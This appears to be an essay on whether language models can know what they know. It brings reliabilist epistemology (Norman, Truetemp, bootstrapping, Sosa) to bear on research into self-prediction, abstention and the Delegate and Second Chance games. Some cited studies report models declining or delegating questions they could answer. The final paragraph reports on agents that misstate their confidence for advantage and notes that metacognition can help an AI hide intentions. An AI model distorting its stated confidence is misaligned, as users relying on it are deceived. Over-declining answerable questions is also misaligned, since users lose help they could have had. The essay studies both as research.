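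*The KK Principle* raises a difficulty for reliabilists. If knowing something means believing it through a reliable process, then to know that she knows, the pupil must know that a reliable process produced her belief about 7 × 8. She has probably never thought about belief-forming processes. But people knew they were drinking water long before anyone knew that water is H₂O, and she can likewise know that she has knowledge without a theory of what knowledge is. The records are also good evidence that her answers come from something reliable, even if she wouldn't put it that way.

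### Norman and Truetemp

The pupil has seen the records and could point to them if asked why she thinks she knows her tables, whereas a model may have no such evidence. Her case shows that public evidence can give second-order knowledge, but not that a reliable process is enough when the believer has no reason to trust it.

Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that reliability isn't enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes his example of Norman, who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York City. The belief is true, but no image or feeling comes with it, and BonJour held that Norman has no justification for it. Hauptli's *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (2013) summarises a later version, in which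 Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. BonJour thought that if Norman had to bet on one of the two beliefs, it would be rational to choose the one about the Attorney General. An outsider who knew about Norman's power could use his beliefs like thermometer readings, but Norman can't, because he has no evidence that he has the power.

Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp is closer to a fine-tuned model. In the passage, which *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* (Sankey, 2022) quotes in full, a surgeon secretly implants a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him think of the result. Truetemp doesn't know the device is there, is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, and never checks a thermometer. When he thinks that it is 104 degrees, he is right, but Lehrer says that he doesn't know that his information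 is correct. If the device instead registered whether Truetemp could answer a question, and made him think "I know this one", he would resemble a model that researchers have trained to predict its own correctness.

In defense of reliabilism, Hauptli quotes Robert Fogelin's observation that most people can tell without looking that their legs are slightly apart, but have no idea how. Nobody thinks them irresponsible for believing it. If knowledge required critical reflection on the source of a belief, people would know very little about the position of their own bodies, and small children would know little about anything. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, also argues that BonJour relies on a questionable idea of what it is to believe rationally and responsibly.

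Goldman later tried to explain why Norman seems not to know. He suggested that people keep mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable, and judge a belief by matching the process that produced it to the closest one on the lists. Clairvoyance resembles extrasensory perception, which most people distrust, so they reject Norman's belief even though his power works in the story. Similar matching could affect judgements about language models. Few people have a settled view of how a model predicts its own success, and the closest process on their lists may be a chatbot making things up.

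Norman's power and Truetemp's device also have no history of learning. Jack Lyons, another reliabilist, thinks readers imagine Norman getting his power from radioactive waste or a surgeon's prank. He holds that a non-inferred belief is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints. Sankey similarly argues that Truetemp's accuracy isn't a skill, because he has never practised telling the temperature as an archer practises shooting. Beebe's *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties* (2004) argues that the story leaves out too much and misleads readers about his situation. According to Sankey, Beebe's point is that Truetemp's brain and thinking would have had to adjust a great deal before the device could work as described.

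These replies are stronger for trained models than for Truetemp. A model that has learned to predict its success from thousands of its own graded answers has had something like practice with corrections. It no longer has access to those answers, but people also keep knowledge after forgetting the evidence for it. In Goldman's example, Sally reads about the health benefits of broccoli in a good newspaper and a year later remembers the benefits but not the article. Her belief is still justified because of how she acquired it.

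The comparison with Sally is weak in one respect, because she once read the article and believed it for the reasons it gave. Training changed the model's weights in response to the marked answers, but the model may never have considered those answers as evidence about itself. Someone who agrees with BonJour will say that the model has never had a reason to trust its predictions, and a reliabilist will say that it doesn't need one. Measuring the model's predictions more precisely won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about knowledge in general.

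Relying on cues may be an advantage. Juan Comesaña proposed that a justified belief must rest on evidence as well as come from a reliable process. Norman's belief fails the first condition because he has no evidence for it. A model that predicts success because the question is about a familiar person meets that condition, at least if a familiarity signal can count as the model's evidence. A model that made its predictions with a direct, infallible inner detector and no evidence would be more like Norman.

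*Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) rejects several of these answers and appeals instead to higher-order defeat, which means, roughly, that something about Norman's situation undermines his right to trust the belief. Goldman had already recognised that evidence can undermine a reliable belief. He imagined a man, Jones, whose parents falsely tell him that his memories of being seven are almost all mistaken. Jones has every reason to trust his parents but still believes the memories. They are accurate, but his belief in them isn't justified, because he ought to have used the evidence against them.

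A model could easily be in Jones's position. Its training text may contain many confident statements that language models cannot tell what they know. If the model accepts these statements and still predicts that it knows the capital of Australia, it is ignoring evidence that its prediction is worthless. On Goldman's account, the prediction wouldn't be knowledge, even if it was accurate. Better evidence about its record of predictions could restore the justification.

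### Which process has to be reliable

According to premise 3 of the argument, the process is reliable, but the process behind a single prediction belongs to many kinds, some more reliable than others. Philosophers call this the generality problem. In a standard example, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near his house. The process behind his belief is a case of perception, of vision, and of seeing a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and these kinds differ in how often they lead to true beliefs.

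Suppose a model outputs "I can answer this" for 900 history questions and 100 questions on eye medicine. It then answers 855 of the history questions and 60 of the medical ones correctly. Forty of the medical questions are about eye drugs, and it gets 16 of those right. One of the 16 is about what a particular drug treats.

| Description of the process | Share of "I can answer this" predictions that are true |
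|---|---|
| Predicting whether it can answer a question | 91.5% |
| Predicting whether it can answer a question about eye medicine | 60% |
| Predicting whether it can answer a question about eye drugs | 40% |
| Predicting whether it can answer this question | 100% |

The prediction about the drug looks like knowledge under the description "predicting whether it can answer a question" and like a poor guess under "eye drugs". The last row is useless as a standard because every true prediction would count as reliable under it. Goldman noted that a process described so narrowly that it happens only once is either completely reliable or completely unreliable.

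One way to describe the process is to use the description people ordinarily give. If asked how Smith came to believe there was a maple tree, people would probably say he saw it. Martin Jönsson found in experiments that people largely agree on such descriptions, and that they judge a belief justified when they think the process they name is reliable. This doesn't help much with models, because people have no familiar words for the ways a model might predict its own success.

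Another approach uses psychology to identify the process. James Beebe and Jack Lyons both identify it with the procedure that a mind actually uses to handle the information, and Lyons adds the conditions that affect how well the procedure works, such as the lighting in which Smith sees the tree. This approach is promising for language models because researchers can investigate the procedure. Yax and colleagues found that trained predictions followed accuracy on questions near the training questions and answer consistency on questions further away. If that reflects a change in how the model makes the prediction, it gives us a reason to assign predictions about history and eye medicine to different processes, regardless of how often the predictions come true. The model could then have second-order knowledge about history but not about eye medicine.

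Beebe's version of the psychological approach divides a procedure into narrower groups of cases whenever doing so changes the success rate. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that this division may continue until it separates true beliefs from false ones, so that every true belief counts as reliable. A similar problem arises for models, since one could always separate the questions on which a firm answer happens to be right from those on which it is wrong.

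Comesaña replies that every theory faces some version of the generality problem. Even someone who says that the pupil knows because she has good evidence must explain what it is for her belief to be based on the records, and Comesaña argues that this explanation faces the same problem. If so, the generality problem gives no special reason to deny that models have second-order knowledge. But when someone claims that a model knows what it knows, the problem is still a reason to ask which questions the claim covers.

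Errors on similar questions can affect whether a correct prediction counts as knowledge. Goldman discussed a driver, Henry, who looks at a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. Henry correctly believes it is a barn, but many philosophers deny that he knows it, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. If a model gives ten answers about eye drugs with equally high confidence and only one is right, it seems to be in Henry's position on that one.

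### Whether 95% is enough

A model may not know that its answer is correct, even on familiar kinds of questions where its predictions of 0.95 come true 95% of the time. An old reason for this doubt comes from lotteries. If you own a ticket in a large lottery, you can be almost certain that it will lose, but BonJour held that you still don't know it will, however many tickets there are and even if it does lose.

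Suppose the model predicts a 0.95 chance of being right on each of 100 questions and is right on 95 of them. If it is justified in believing of each question that it knows the answer, it seems justified in believing that it knows all 100. But if the questions are independent, the chance that all 100 answers are right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Requiring a higher score doesn't avoid the problem, because it recurs with a longer list of questions.

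A reliabilist can answer that perception isn't perfect either. If you correctly recognise your friends at a distance 95% of the time, you can still know that the person across the street is Anna. The kind of evidence you have seems to be what matters. In a lottery, your evidence from the odds is the same for the winning ticket as for the losing ones, whereas Anna usually looks different from a stranger.

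Predictor C, which gave 0.9 to every history question, is like the owner of a lottery ticket, because it has the same evidence about the five history questions that the model gets wrong as about the 45 that the model gets right. A prediction that would have been lower if the model hadn't stored the answer is more like recognising Anna. So the lottery problem is more serious for predictions based only on a question's difficulty than for those that respond to what this model has stored.

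The contrast between the ticket and Anna depends on Nozick's condition, which philosophers are still trying to repair because it causes trouble at the second level. If your belief about the capital of Australia were false, you would presumably still think it was true, so your belief that you aren't mistaken fails the condition even when you are right. Becker, in *Dretskean Sensitivity and Higher-Level Knowledge*, tries to avoid this by applying the condition to a person's reasons instead of their beliefs.

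BonJour also extended the lottery argument to perception. Agatha sees a cup on her desk. She knows that a demon has chosen 100 people, of whom 99 will see a real cup and one will hallucinate one. Her cup is real, but BonJour denied that she knows this, for the same reason that a ticket holder doesn't know that her ticket will lose. If he is right, a model that reports a 95% chance of being correct may be in a worse position to know than one that simply outputs "I know this", because its report includes the chance that it is wrong. This is hard to accept, because most people know that they occasionally misperceive things, and remembering this doesn't stop them from knowing what is on their desks.

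Someone who accepts BonJour's verdict can still say that the model knows that it very probably knows. Reliabilists have begun to develop theories of such degrees of confidence. An obvious proposal is that a degree of confidence is justified if the process that produces it is well calibrated. Goldman objected that someone who is right 70% of the time and therefore has 70% confidence in every opinion, as Predictor A does, would be perfectly calibrated, but their confidence could still be unjustified.

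In 2016, Weng Hong Tang proposed instead that a justified degree of confidence must rest on some ground and roughly equal the probability of being right given that ground. Predictor C meets this standard. Its ground is that the question is about history, and the model gets 90% of history questions right. On Tang's account, an estimate of difficulty could therefore give a model a justified opinion about its chances on a question, even if it couldn't give the model knowledge that it knows the answer.

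### A score that may be off by 0.10

Even a reliable prediction can be too imprecise to give knowledge. Predictions of success have a margin of error, like the estimates Williamson's observer makes of a distant tree's height.

Suppose a model counts as knowing an answer if it gives that answer on at least 75% of runs. On one question its score is 0.80, and its scores can be up to 0.10 too high or too low, so its real success rate is between 0.70 and 0.90. If the real rate is exactly 0.80, the model knows the answer. But it doesn't know that it does, because a rate below 75%, such as 0.72, could have produced the same score.

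Because the scores can be off by as much as 0.10, only a score of at least 0.85 guarantees that the model's real success rate reaches the 0.75 line. When the real rate is 0.95 or more, the score is always that high. When the rate is between 0.75 and 0.95, whether the score reaches 0.85 depends on the size and direction of the error. If the scores were never off by more than 0.02, this uncertain range would shrink to between 0.75 and 0.79.

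Williamson's argument therefore gives a reason to expect gaps in a model's second-order knowledge, mostly on questions it only just knows, but no reason to expect them on questions it answers correctly every time. The calculation assumes that the score is always within 0.10 of the rate. If it were within 0.10 only most of the time, a score of 0.85 would leave some chance that the rate was below the threshold, and the lottery problem would arise again.

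The calculation also relies on the fact that the scores are accurate to within 0.10. A reliabilist may say that this only has to be true, but others will ask how the model could know it.

### Marking one's own answers

In 2000, Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes her petrol gauge without any reason to think that it works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right on this occasion. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. The gauge does work, and looking, deduction and induction are reliable processes, so reliabilism seems to imply that she now knows that the gauge is reliable, even though she has never checked the tank. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

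Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that the problem arises for any theory, not just reliabilism, that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know that the source is reliable. The obvious remedy is to hold that a source can give someone knowledge only if they know that it is reliable. According to *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, Cohen calls this principle KR. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* reports that Goldman, Nozick, Sosa and many others reject it. Ernest Sosa, quoted in Wright's *Frictional Coherentism* (2011), sees a difficulty either way. If we accept KR, it is hard to see how anyone could learn that perception is reliable, since the evidence would have to come from perception. If we reject it, we seem to allow reasoning like Roxanne's.

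A model that marks its own answers does what Roxanne does. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, having predicted a 95% chance of being right on each. It then checks each answer against what it believes. It believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so it marks "Sydney" as correct. If it still believes everything it said, it will give itself 100 out of 100 and conclude that its predictions were slightly too low.

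Real models can do a little better, because they sometimes reject an answer they have just given. Gemma 3 27B rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. At those rates, a model with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones would reject about 11 and accept the other 89. Its estimated accuracy would be 89%, which is still 19 points too high.

Philosophers have tried to say what is wrong with bootstrapping without denying that people gain knowledge by trusting their senses. Some object to investigations that could never count against the hypothesis. Roxanne could have gone on for years without finding an error, and so could a model that always agrees with itself. This objection applies less clearly to Gemma, which did find errors. Jonathan Weisberg argues that the problem is that Roxanne's beliefs about the tank come entirely from the gauge but seem to support its reliability more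 than the readings alone do. Gemma has the same problem to the extent that its marks come from the same stored beliefs as its answers. *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge* (Becker, 2013) argues instead that reliabilism doesn't allow bootstrapping at all, once we replace the crude idea of reliability that the bootstrapping objection uses.

Researchers marked the models' answers against an answer key, which is like opening the tank and measuring the petrol, so the trained self-predictions in earlier sections didn't come from bootstrapping. The researchers learned from this check that the predictions were reliable, but under KR the model must know that too.

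Researchers could give the model its test results, which would put it in much the same position as the pupil with her teacher's records. A strict defender of KR would then ask how the model knows that it has read the results correctly, but would also have to ask how the pupil knows that her eyes work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* notes that requiring people to know first that a source is reliable leads to the ancient problem of the criterion, in which every check on a source needs a further check. Applied consistently, KR threatens the pupil's knowledge of her times tables as well as the model's knowledge of itself. Under a weaker rule that required only some independent evidence of reliability, Roxanne would lack knowledge, but the pupil and a model that knew its test results could have it.

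### Animal and reflective knowledge

Sosa's position lies between BonJour's and Goldman's. He distinguishes animal knowledge, which requires a true belief that comes from an ability, from reflective knowledge, which also requires a view of how one came to be right. Mattey (2002), in *Externalism and the Truth Connection*, suggests that much of the dispute would disappear if philosophers accepted both kinds. Reliabilists would be describing animal knowledge, and Lehrer reflective knowledge when he denies that Truetemp knows his information is correct.

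According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sosa holds that a belief must be true *because of* the believer's ability to count as animal knowledge. A true belief from a reliable process is therefore not enough. In a well-known example, someone believes that a person in the room owns a Ford, because Mr Nogot has given them misleading evidence that he does. Mr Havit, who is also in the room, happens to own one. The belief is true and reasonable, but its truth is unrelated to the reasoning behind it.

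Self-predictions can be lucky in this way too. Suppose a model predicts that it knows the capital of Australia because it strongly associates Australia with Sydney. When it answers, a separate mechanism that retrieves facts about parliaments produces "Canberra". If that mechanism is reliable, the model did know the answer, but its prediction was right only by luck, since the association behind it would have led to the wrong city. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the cue behind a prediction is connected to whatever makes the answer correct.

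Second-order knowledge need not be reflective knowledge, although *Stratified Virtue Epistemology* describes Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge as roughly the difference between knowing and knowing that you know. The distinction can apply again at the second level, so a model could have either animal or reflective knowledge that it knows the capital of Australia. If a reliable cue leads the model to believe that it knows the capital, it may have animal knowledge that it knows. Reflective knowledge that it knows would also require some grasp of why its self-prediction is trustworthy.

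The distinction between animal and reflective knowledge fits these cases better than a single yes or no. Truetemp with the altered device would have at most animal knowledge that he can answer a question. The pupil has something closer to reflective knowledge that she knows her tables, since she understands what the records are and why they bear on her. A model with an accurate P(IK) but no information about its own record would be like Truetemp. Giving it the record in a form it could understand and use might make it like the pupil.

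Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge makes it possible to say exactly what a particular model has, which the phrase "knows that it knows" does not. Critics may still object that the distinction only renames the disagreement. BonJour could reply that animal knowledge isn't really knowledge, and Goldman could reply that reflective knowledge is just more knowledge, about a different subject.

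### Second-order knowledge without first-person access

None of these objections shows that inference from cues is the wrong kind of process for gaining second-order knowledge, because they would apply equally to an inner monitor. They concern whether the believer has reason to trust the process, how widely it works and how precise it is. A monitor that inspected stored facts directly could still be inaccurate on new topics or off by 0.10, and a model that used it without any reason to trust it would be in Norman's position.

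However, a model can have second-order knowledge without having a specially first-person kind of self-knowledge. The pupil knows something about herself, but she learned it the same way her mother did. An outside observer who predicts a model's correct answers from a reliable cue can know that the model knows them. If the model uses the same cue and realises that the prediction is about itself, it can also know this without privileged access.

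A model could also have privileged access to its own states without second-order knowledge. For example, it might detect through that access how strongly it is inclined to say "Sydney" and wrongly conclude that it knows the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

The two can occur together, and then a model might know more than an outsider could. If the teacher had mixed up two pupils' files, the girl and her mother would both have relied on the wrong record. The girl could have discovered the mistake by trying to recall seven times eight and failing, while her mother would have had to ask her.

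## What the difference means for honesty and for declining to answer

The girl with the mixed-up records has a reason to care how she knows her tables, but someone who asks a language model a question mostly wants a right answer, or a warning when the model is likely to be wrong. An outside observer's estimate of whether the model is right might serve that purpose as well as anything the model knows about itself.

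### When to answer

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, takes off c points for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − (1 − p)c points on average. This is above zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

so the model should answer if p is above that threshold and decline if it is below. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the threshold is 0.75. A model with a 90% chance of being right gains 0.6 points on average by answering, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. If wrong answers cost nothing, the threshold is 0 and the model should guess at everything.

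*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) states the same rule in reverse, starting from the confidence threshold. It proposes that tests tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t = 0.75, the penalty is again 3. A model that follows these instructions correctly for every t has what the paper calls "behavioral calibration", even if it never states a probability.

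For this rule, only the quality of p matters, not where p came from. The model from the earlier example got 45 of 50 history questions and 25 of 50 chemistry questions right. With a penalty of 3, it would score as follows if it used each predictor to decide when to answer.

| What decides | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it answers everything) | 70 | 30 | −20 |
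| Predictor A: always 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor B: 0.6 if right, 0.5 if wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor B, recalibrated | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Predictor C: 0.9 for history, 0.5 for chemistry | 45 | 5 | 30 |

Both of Predictor B's estimates are below 0.75, so the model declines every question until somebody recalibrates the estimates. Predictor C earns 30 points using only the model's marks in two subjects.

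### What an outside predictor can add

Researchers often describe this kind of choice in terms of coverage, the share of questions a system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. *Generalized Correctness Models* compared ways of deciding which of Llama 3 70B's answers to keep. At a risk of 5%, the predictor trained on eight models' results allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama's own probabilities and 10.8% more than a predictor trained only on Llama's results. The paper doesn't specify whether these gains are percentage points or relative increases. If Llama's own probabilities had allowed 40 answers out of 100, the first gain would mean 70 answers in percentage points, but only 52 as a relative increase.

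The coverage figures are unfair to Llama because they compare trained predictors built on other models with Llama without training on this task. Llama's probabilities came from asking it whether its answers were right, and their AUROC on MMLU was only 0.584. After training on its own results, Llama reached 0.788, much closer to the combined predictor's 0.849. Even the predictor trained only on Llama's results was a copy of Qwen3 8B. The figures do show that a company could do well at choosing which answers to send to customers without access to any knowledge the model may have of itself.

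Sometimes even a separate confidence estimate for each question doesn't improve decisions about whether to answer. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,000 trivia questions, which they could answer themselves or pass to a larger model for a points penalty. A simple outside rule, which compared the model's calibrated confidence with the larger model's accuracy minus the penalty, earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. A rule that used each model's overall accuracy for every question, instead of its confidence, did just as well. The gain therefore came from applying the scoring rule correctly, not from knowing which questions a model could answer.

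### Where an observer has no record

The route might matter, first, because an outside predictor learns from marked answers, and a new topic may have none. *Generalized Correctness Models* tested a predictor trained on MMLU on trivia questions. It ranked the answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia did (AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.895), but its expected calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023. Errors of that size can reverse a decision about whether to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and the true chance of being right is 0.70. An estimate of 0.80 then predicts an average gain of 0.2 points from answering, when the true average is a loss of 0.2.

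Recalibrating on 5% of the trivia data lowered the ECE to 0.031, so the observer needed only a small record. Its task was easier than P(IK)'s, though, because it was given the model's answers.

Retraining can make the record of a model's past answers outdated. Suppose a hospital teaches a model its own rules for prescribing. The old record shows the model failing questions about those rules, so an observer who relies on it will tell the model to decline questions it can now answer. Results from other models can partly replace an outdated record. The combined predictor had never trained on Qwen3 32B's results, but it predicted that model's correctness as well as a predictor trained on them. But other models' results would not show what one hospital had taught its model.

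A model that could detect what it had stored would have an advantage in both cases, but a self-prediction doesn't have this advantage just because it comes from the model. P(IK) lost calibration on unfamiliar tasks, and Fu and colleagues' fixed adapter became less reliable as the model learned new facts. This is a reason to prefer estimates that change with what the model knows, wherever they come from.

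### The Delegate Game

A model's estimate of its own correctness is useful only if it affects what the model does. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested whether models act on their confidence, using two games inspired by experiments in which animals can decline a test. The games don't use confidence ratings, because a model could produce a plausible rating by imitating what people write.

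In the Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate work as a team to answer as many questions correctly as possible. Ackerman first recorded how the model answered each question on its own. The model then saw the results of a practice round, which showed how good the teammate was, and could answer each new question or pass it to the teammate. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should keep the questions it has more than a 60% chance of getting right.

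A model could play quite well by passing on questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore measured how closely the model's choices followed its earlier success after adjusting for cues such as the question's subject, its length and, for the science questions, its human difficulty rating. For some models, the adjustment also included the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the remaining correlation was at most 0.3, where 1 would mean a model kept exactly the questions it could answer. Choices followed the spread of a model's answer probabilities more closely than its success, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better.

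The surface cues were often at least as influential, but nearly 30% of the cues that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. Several models, for example, delegated more of the factual questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than its better player would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

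The remaining correlation is evidence that models use something beyond the listed cues, but not necessarily information about themselves. The adjustments didn't include how often other models got each question right, so part of the 0.3 could still come from some questions being harder for models in general.

Another worry is that the possible answers compete with the option to delegate. A model strongly inclined towards one answer could then choose it over delegating without assessing its chances of being right. Ackerman tested this by having some of the models first choose only whether to answer or delegate, then showing them the question again if they chose to answer. The effect was smaller but mostly remained.

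Ackerman also tried a game with no teammate, in which the model gained a point for a right answer, lost a point for a wrong one, and could pass. Here c is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The results were similar, but the choices followed the apparent difficulty of the questions more closely than in the Delegate Game.

Ackerman reran the Delegate Game with different random selections of questions and found the same pattern. Two other groups, using different designs, have also found that models act on their confidence. You et al. found that all seven models in their main experiment asked for help more often when they were less confident, and Kumaran et al. found the same for abstaining.

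### Acting on confidence badly

These later experiments also show how far models are from following the answer-or-decline rule. When Kumaran and colleagues let GPT-4o abstain without giving it a threshold, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. That cutoff would suit a penalty of about 3.3 points per wrong answer. But only 69% of the answers it gave were right, up from 64% when it had to answer everything, so under that penalty it would have lost points by answering. When the researchers did state a threshold, GPT-4o was far too cautious. When told to answer if it was more than about 46% confident, it still abstained half the time on questions where its confidence was 80%.

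You et al. found that models asked for help even when doing so was a mistake whatever their estimate of p. In the main experiment, a right answer earned 1 point, whether it came from the model or from an expert, and a wrong one earned 0. The penalty for waiting for the expert was up to 1.5 points. At that penalty, a model that asked for help scored at most −0.5, which is worse than answering wrongly by itself. The seven models still asked on 21% to 94% of trials. In a wider test of 46 models, 16 clearly asked more than half the time at the highest penalty.

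Arithmetic was part of the problem. When the researchers replaced the questions with numbers for accuracy and penalty, the seven models chose the better option on only 59% to 69% of trials. Giving them the expected score for each option raised this to between 83% and nearly 100%. So a model may estimate its chance of being right quite well and still decline at the wrong times.

Training can improve these decisions. In three models, it cut the points lost through bad choices by 59% to 87% on new questions, though the models became less consistent across situations where asking was worth the same. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to answer or decline according to a confidence target in the prompt, so no outside rule has to convert their confidence into a decision. The paper notes that an earlier attempt failed to make models behave differently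 for different targets.

### The Second Chance Game

The Delegate Game tests whether a model can tell if it would answer a question correctly, while Ackerman's other game tests whether it can tell what its answer would be. In the second game, the model sees a question it has answered before, without its earlier answer, and is told, perhaps falsely, that the answer was wrong. It then has to give a different answer, which it could do by anticipating its original answer and avoiding it.

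Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the message said only that the response had been lost. Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers after that message and 60% after being told it was wrong. The increase is 40 percentage points out of a possible 80, so the model scores 0.5. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

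A model could also raise its score by guessing at random, choosing implausible options or making its answers noisier. Ackerman could rule out all three explanations on both multiple-choice sets only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. An earlier report on the games, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that when GPT-4o changed its answer to a factual question, it switched to its second most probable option 73% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if it had picked at random from the other three options.

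The models were more likely to change their answer if they had been unsure of it at first. This doesn't fit the idea that they anticipate their answers, because a model that does so should be best able to avoid an answer when it is much more likely to give that answer than any other.

### What "I know this" conveys

The route might also matter because people draw conclusions from how a model expresses its confidence. "I know this" sounds like a statement about the speaker. If a model produces those words only because such questions are usually easy, a listener may wrongly think they reflect something about this model and this question.

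Using public evidence about oneself isn't what makes "I know this" misleading. If a patient asks a doctor whether she can diagnose his rash, and she says, "I get 95% of rashes right," she hasn't misled him, even though she is relying on a record that the hospital manager could read just as well.

Now suppose the doctor says "I know what this is" after barely glancing at the rash, because most rashes are easy for any doctor. She may be right just as often, but the patient will wrongly think she has recognised his rash. This matters if he then remembers that he has just been in the tropics. The trip might make little difference if she had recognised the rash, but it should worry him if she was going by how easy rashes usually are, because his may be unusual.

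A listener can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose he knows that a model gets 90% of history questions right. If the model used Predictor C, it would say "I know this" about every history question, so he would learn nothing new from hearing it. But if he assumes that the model is four times as likely to say this when it is right as when it is wrong, he will raise the odds that the answer is right from 9:1 to 36:1, or about 97%. If acting on a wrong answer would lose him 19 points, he should act only on answers that are more than 95% likely to be right, so he will rely on an answer that he should have ignored.

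Literally, "I know this" means only that the speaker knows, and leaves open how they found out. The pupil who learned from her teacher's records that she knows her tables can say so without misleading anybody, because the records are about her, just as the doctor's success rate is about the doctor. An estimate of general difficulty isn't about the speaker, and a model that relied on one could avoid misleading the listener by saying "most models get questions like this right". The listener needs to know how specific the estimate is to this model and this question, more than whether it came from introspection.

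Models, too, can be influenced by statements of confidence in their reasoning that carry no information. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" into models' reasoning just before they decided whether to answer a question or use a tool. Across nine open models and two tasks, the models used the tool more often after the second sentence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. But a median of only 42% of the changed decisions suited what the model could do without help, 2 points better than changing decisions at random.

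### Calibration and self-knowledge as parts of honesty

Kadavath and colleagues treat honesty in AI systems as an umbrella term for several overlapping aims, which *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and non-deceptiveness. Calibration and self-knowledge are rightly listed separately, because recalibrating a model's scores from outside doesn't improve its self-knowledge, and a model that can tell what it knows may still sound much too cautious.

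The entry for self-knowledge covers both whether systems know what they know and whether they accurately predict their own behaviour and reasoning. A model could predict its own successes accurately by judging how hard questions are. That would satisfy the second part, but whether the model knows what it knows would still be in dispute.

Other definitions of honesty depend more on how the prediction is made. The survey counts a model as honest if it has self-knowledge and also faithfully expresses what it knows. Attaching an outside predictor to a chatbot might give its users excellent warnings, but it wouldn't make the chatbot itself more honest by this definition. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) defines an honest model as one that can put everything it represents internally into words and doesn't misrepresent its internal states. A model that represents only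 that a question is easy but says "I know this" arguably fails that test, even if it is right 95% of the time.

Self-knowledge doesn't guarantee honesty, because a model that can tell it doesn't know an answer may still claim to know it. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies agents that distort their stated confidence when a user will use it to decide whether to rely on them. The more accurate such an agent's private estimate is, the better it can judge when a false report would benefit it. Ackerman similarly said in a 2026 conference presentation that metacognition can help an agent hide its intentions and deceive people. The Second Chance Game rewards a harmless form of the same skill, since a model does well by working out what it would say and then saying something else.
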